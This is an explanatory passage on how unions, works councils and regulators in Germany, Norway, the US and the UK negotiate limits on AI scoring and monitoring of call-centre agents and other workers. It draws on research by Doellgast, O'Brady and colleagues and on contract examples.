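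Scoring every call gives fairer averages than scoring a small sample. If a call-centre agent's marks typically vary by 15 points from call to call, an average of eight calls will often be five points too high or too low by chance. Two equally good agents could easily average seven points apart. If each agent takes 1,000 calls, scoring all of them nearly removes this error. A contract could allow managers to use the averages but forbid them to search for individual mistakes. O'Brady mentions one union agreement that already bans keyword searches to track calls.

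### What the scores treat as good service

Employers had narrow ideas of good service before they had language models. A union official told O'Brady and Doellgast that agents had to say "always happy to help you out with that", even though rigid scripts made conversations with customers worse. At another workplace, an agent got into trouble for saying "service" instead of "services". *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020), written for the agents' union, reports a 2017 survey of 2,100 US call-centre workers in which 25% had to use scripts word for word and another 39% could change them only slightly.

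Software can easily check for a required phrase, but "empathy" is much harder to score. A model that reads only a transcript has to rely on the words, because it cannot detect whether a voice is kind or sarcastic. An agent who says "I completely understand how frustrating that must be" gives the model more evidence of empathy than one who quietly fixes the bill in two minutes, though the customer may prefer the second agent. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work probably does not cover scores based on a transcript.

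Requiring agents to sound cheerful can also harm them. Doellgast and O'Brady cite research linking anxiety and depression to jobs in which people have to show customers emotions they do not feel. An agent can sometimes stop pretending without losing marks if supervisors only sample calls, but she has to keep it up all day if software scores every call.

Some measures also lower agents' scores for things they cannot control. One company in O'Brady and Doellgast's study counted it against an agent if a customer called again within 30 days, even about something else. At another, a technical-support agent lost marks for transferring customers who wanted to pay a bill, though she had no way to take payments herself. If an employer trains software to predict customers' ratings, the predictions may reflect customers' anger at the company's prices.

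Such predictions do less damage when employers use them as advice. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that some employers used AI call assessments and predicted customer scores only for coaching, while others used them directly in performance evaluations. Workers who received them as coaching could consider the context and follow the suggestions that made sense. In evaluations, much of that context was lost and the results became more arbitrary.

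### The German veto and the Norwegian regulator

Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady compared call centres at two similar telecoms companies in *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (2022). Employee representatives at both companies limited remote monitoring, although they had different legal powers.

The German company had a works council, made up of elected employees who negotiate with management. German law requires the council's approval before an employer introduces technology that can be used to monitor performance, so the employer cannot avoid negotiations by promising not to use the monitoring functions. Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, reports that management agreed to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out its digitalisation plans for the next two years.

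Doellgast and colleagues describe the rules at Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecoms company, in more detail.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Individual results | Managers receive performance data only for groups of at least five employees |
| An employee's own data | She can see it and choose whether to share it, and her team leader may not ask for it |
| Purpose | Analytics should improve the working environment and support management decisions, not monitor individuals |
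| Emotions | The company may not use speech analytics to monitor them |
| Listening to calls | Agreements regulate when team leaders may listen and for how long |
| Decisions | Software may not make them without human oversight |

These rules mostly cover how software is used rather than what type it is, so they would apply to language models as well as older tools. A model could still score each call, as long as managers saw only the group's results.

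A minimum group size does not guarantee anonymity. Suppose a manager sees that six agents average 70 points and that the five other than Anna average 72. The six have 420 points in total and the five have 360, so Anna has 60. Deutsche Telekom's agreement deals with this by requiring databases that allow no conclusions about individuals, which means somebody has to check which combinations of groups a manager can request.

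A joint committee of managers and employee representatives assesses the risks of new software and decides whether it needs formal negotiation. An expert group with equal numbers from each side then reviews how the company uses employee data and AI analytics, and holds regular evaluation workshops. IBM Germany has a similar council under a 2020 agreement on AI. It hears employees' objections to AI tools and can correct the tools' recommendations. Works councillors at both companies thought the agreements had improved health and safety, but they were judging agreements they had helped to negotiate.

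In Norway, management introduced AI software that increased surveillance, along with a system that recorded workers' screens. When negotiations failed, the union complained to the national data protection authority, which ruled the screen monitoring illegal. Management then resumed negotiations. A joint taskforce later restricted how far an AI speech-analytics tool could be used to identify individuals' performance.

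The German approach can stop a harmful system before anyone has to work under it, whereas the Norwegian union had to wait for a regulator. But Doellgast points out to Greco that Norway's data protection laws cover all workers, while many Germans have a weak works council or no collective agreement.

Limits on individual data protect agents from being singled out, but they leave the definition of good service largely to the employer. A team of five can still get a low average because its members do not sound cheerful enough. The limits also make it harder for managers to see who needs training, unless the employee chooses to share her results or a team leader happens to hear a bad call. O'Brady told Isaacs that managers in German and Italian companies often accept team-only monitoring because it encourages professionalism and avoids some of the costs of unhealthy work.

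### American contracts and the people who enforce them

US unions have much weaker rights over the design of monitoring, so more depends on the contract and on local representatives. The 2012 agreement let agents choose between electronic monitoring and having a supervisor sit beside them. It allowed discipline based on monitoring only for serious matters, such as fraud or gross abuse of a customer, or after attempts to help the agent improve had failed.

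Union officials complained that words such as "could" and "may" in other contracts gave managers too much discretion. A limit on the number of monitored calls could cause a similar dispute if software scores every call, because the company might argue that a call counts as monitored only when a person listens to it. A union would need a clause saying that automated scoring counts as monitoring.

Representatives enforce the contracts mainly through grievances, which are formal complaints that management has broken an agreement. One shop steward described challenging a final warning given to an agent who had not made a "quality offer" to a customer. She asked the company for the agent's training and coaching records and for proof that anyone had coached the agent on that kind of call. At the company with the limit of 30 observations a year, the union checked regularly with employees that managers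 stayed within it. At another, union officials gave awards for bad management practices and publicised the winners in their newsletter.

This kind of enforcement depends on workers being willing to complain. O'Brady says grievances have fallen among agents who work from home, because they worry about losing the arrangement.

Even with a union, most of the agents in the 2017 survey worked under strict monitoring:

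- About 70% said their employer used monitoring data mainly for discipline.
- More than 70% considered their performance measures unreasonable.
- 87% reported high or very high stress at their call centre.
- More than half had been prescribed medication for stress or anxiety.

Among workers with high personal stress, 70% had to follow scripts exactly or with only slight changes, compared with 47% of those with low stress. About a third of workers at the two least stressful companies reported very high stress, compared with over 60% at most of the others. The company with the least stress trained its agents better and used monitoring less often for discipline.

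The 2021 article analysed 1,894 of these responses and found that workers who rated their union as more helpful reported less emotional exhaustion. A union rating one standard deviation higher was associated with exhaustion about 0.21 standard deviations lower. In the statistical model, fairer measures and managers' use of monitoring for training accounted for a little over 40% of this link.

Exhaustion could also be the cause rather than the effect, since exhausted people may view their union and their targets more negatively. The analysis includes only 5.4% of the workers invited, and those included all had a union and answered only once. The interviews give better evidence that unions caused some improvements, because interviewees described specific rules and warnings that representatives challenged.

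Comparisons between countries also suggest that legal powers matter. *Collective voice under decentralized bargaining* (Doellgast, 2010) compared four matched telecoms call centres. The two in Germany gave agents broad skills and discretion, while the two in the United States relied on narrow jobs and tight discipline. In a newer study of Canada, the United States and Germany, O'Brady, Doellgast and Starcevic (2025) found that strong collective representation limited the intensity of monitoring and the use of discipline for remote workers.

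### When workers changed the system

A works council can limit what software does to workers without giving them a say in what its results mean. Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (*Between control and participation*, 2024) found this at a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees. The company used wearable and fixed sensors to record warehouse workers' movements for two weeks at a time. Software recognised actions such as walking, bending and lifting, then calculated walking distances, waiting times and the share of awkward movements.

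The works council's IT committee examined the software, and the company tried it at four sites before the two sides signed an agreement. Workers could refuse to take part, the data had to be anonymous, and the company could use it only to improve processes. The software could monitor individuals in real time, but the agreement forbade it. The negotiations also helped persuade management not to seek job cuts or higher performance targets.

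Management needed workers' cooperation while it collected data. Workers who distrusted the project took off their sensors or deliberately slowed down, and some called themselves "lab rats". Engineers asked them about machine faults and awkward workstations, and managers held meetings to reassure them.

Engineers, data scientists and local managers then analysed the measurements without the workers. They suggested changes such as new shelving, packaging machines and layouts with less walking. These changes may well have made the work easier, but the workers had no say in which problems mattered most. The researchers interviewed managers and technical staff at length but spoke to workers only informally during a two-day visit, so the study contains little evidence of what workers would have proposed.

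Call-centre agents have less of this bargaining power because their employer already records their calls and can start scoring old recordings without asking anyone to wear a sensor. Agents therefore depend more on a legal right to negotiate.

Doellgast and colleagues describe how an employer in Las Vegas introduced an app that set the order in which hotel housekeepers cleaned their rooms, which they had previously chosen themselves. Their union's 2018 contract gave it the right to bargain over new technology while the contract was still in force. The union requested the app's data, and a member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of cases in which someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Housekeepers also recorded where the app sent them and drew maps of the inefficient zigzag routes.

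The union then brought the app's developers into the negotiations and showed them the maps. The resulting agreement gave housekeepers back their discretion and made excessive workloads easier to detect. By this account, which comes from a researcher at the union, the agreement changed how the system organised work as well as limiting what managers could see. The union was in a strong position because 60,000 members had been ready to strike over technology. Call-centre agents could use a similar method by collecting calls that a model had scored badly and asking managers to score them without seeing the model's scores.

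### Who is covered, and what happens after signing

Most workers have nobody to negotiate for them in this way. According to the University of Bonn (2025), only one in three private-sector employees in Germany had a works council in 2024. In the United States, Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that two-fifths of union members surveyed in 2025 had contract provisions on such technology. But Equitable Growth (2026) warns that unions may be least active where the tools are most common. Call-centre employers can also move work to an outside contractor. In the 2017 survey, 67% of agents said managers had used the possibility of layoffs to justify changes in how they ran the workplace.

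Worker representatives with a right to negotiate over monitoring software may not understand it. Doellgast and colleagues cite research on a German engineering company and a food-delivery company where works councils struggled to understand and monitor algorithmic systems. German law helps works councils bring in an outside AI expert. Parcelforce, a British delivery company, agreed to give local union representatives the same training as depot managers on the system that tracks how people drive. An expert can explain a vendor's documents, but representatives also need sample scores to see how the system evaluates real work.

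Kuldova (2025) is more pessimistic in *Algorithmic Governance, Power, and Social Dialogue in White-Collar Work in Norway*, calling these talks "negotiating the impossible" because employers are backed by large technology and auditing companies and union representatives are not. Norway's strong labour laws evidently do not remove that imbalance.

A system can also change after both sides have signed an agreement. *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, Rolf's guide for union negotiators, covers AI management functions in Salesforce, which many companies already use to keep customer records. If a vendor adds call scoring to a product like this, the employer may not have to buy anything, so a duty to consult before a purchase might not apply. German law should still require the works council's approval for a new monitoring function, but the council has to find out about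 it first.

An update to the model behind an existing score is even easier to miss, although it can make the scores harsher or more generous, as it did with the Brazilian essays. An agreement could require the employer to report every change of model or rubric and to re-score a fixed set of calls before using the new scores. The Las Vegas union's right to reopen negotiations would also help here.

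Employers worry that negotiation takes too long. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel, in an analysis for the employer-backed German Economic Institute, found that in 2018 more than 90% of managements either agreed with their works council from the start or eventually negotiated a solution. They also found no significant link between having a works council and how digitalised a company was. Neither result shows how long negotiations took, and a delay of several months could be expensive when vendors release new models often. But works councillors at Deutsche Telekom and IBM said that a standard procedure made opposition to costly IT projects less likely.

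Under a 2020 agreement between Britain's Royal Mail and its union, management consults the union while a new technology is still a concept, and a trial can last no more than 90 days. The terms of each trial include criteria for success. If the trial meets them and the business case is approved, the technology is rolled out more widely. For software that scores calls, the criteria could include how often experienced agents agree with its scores.
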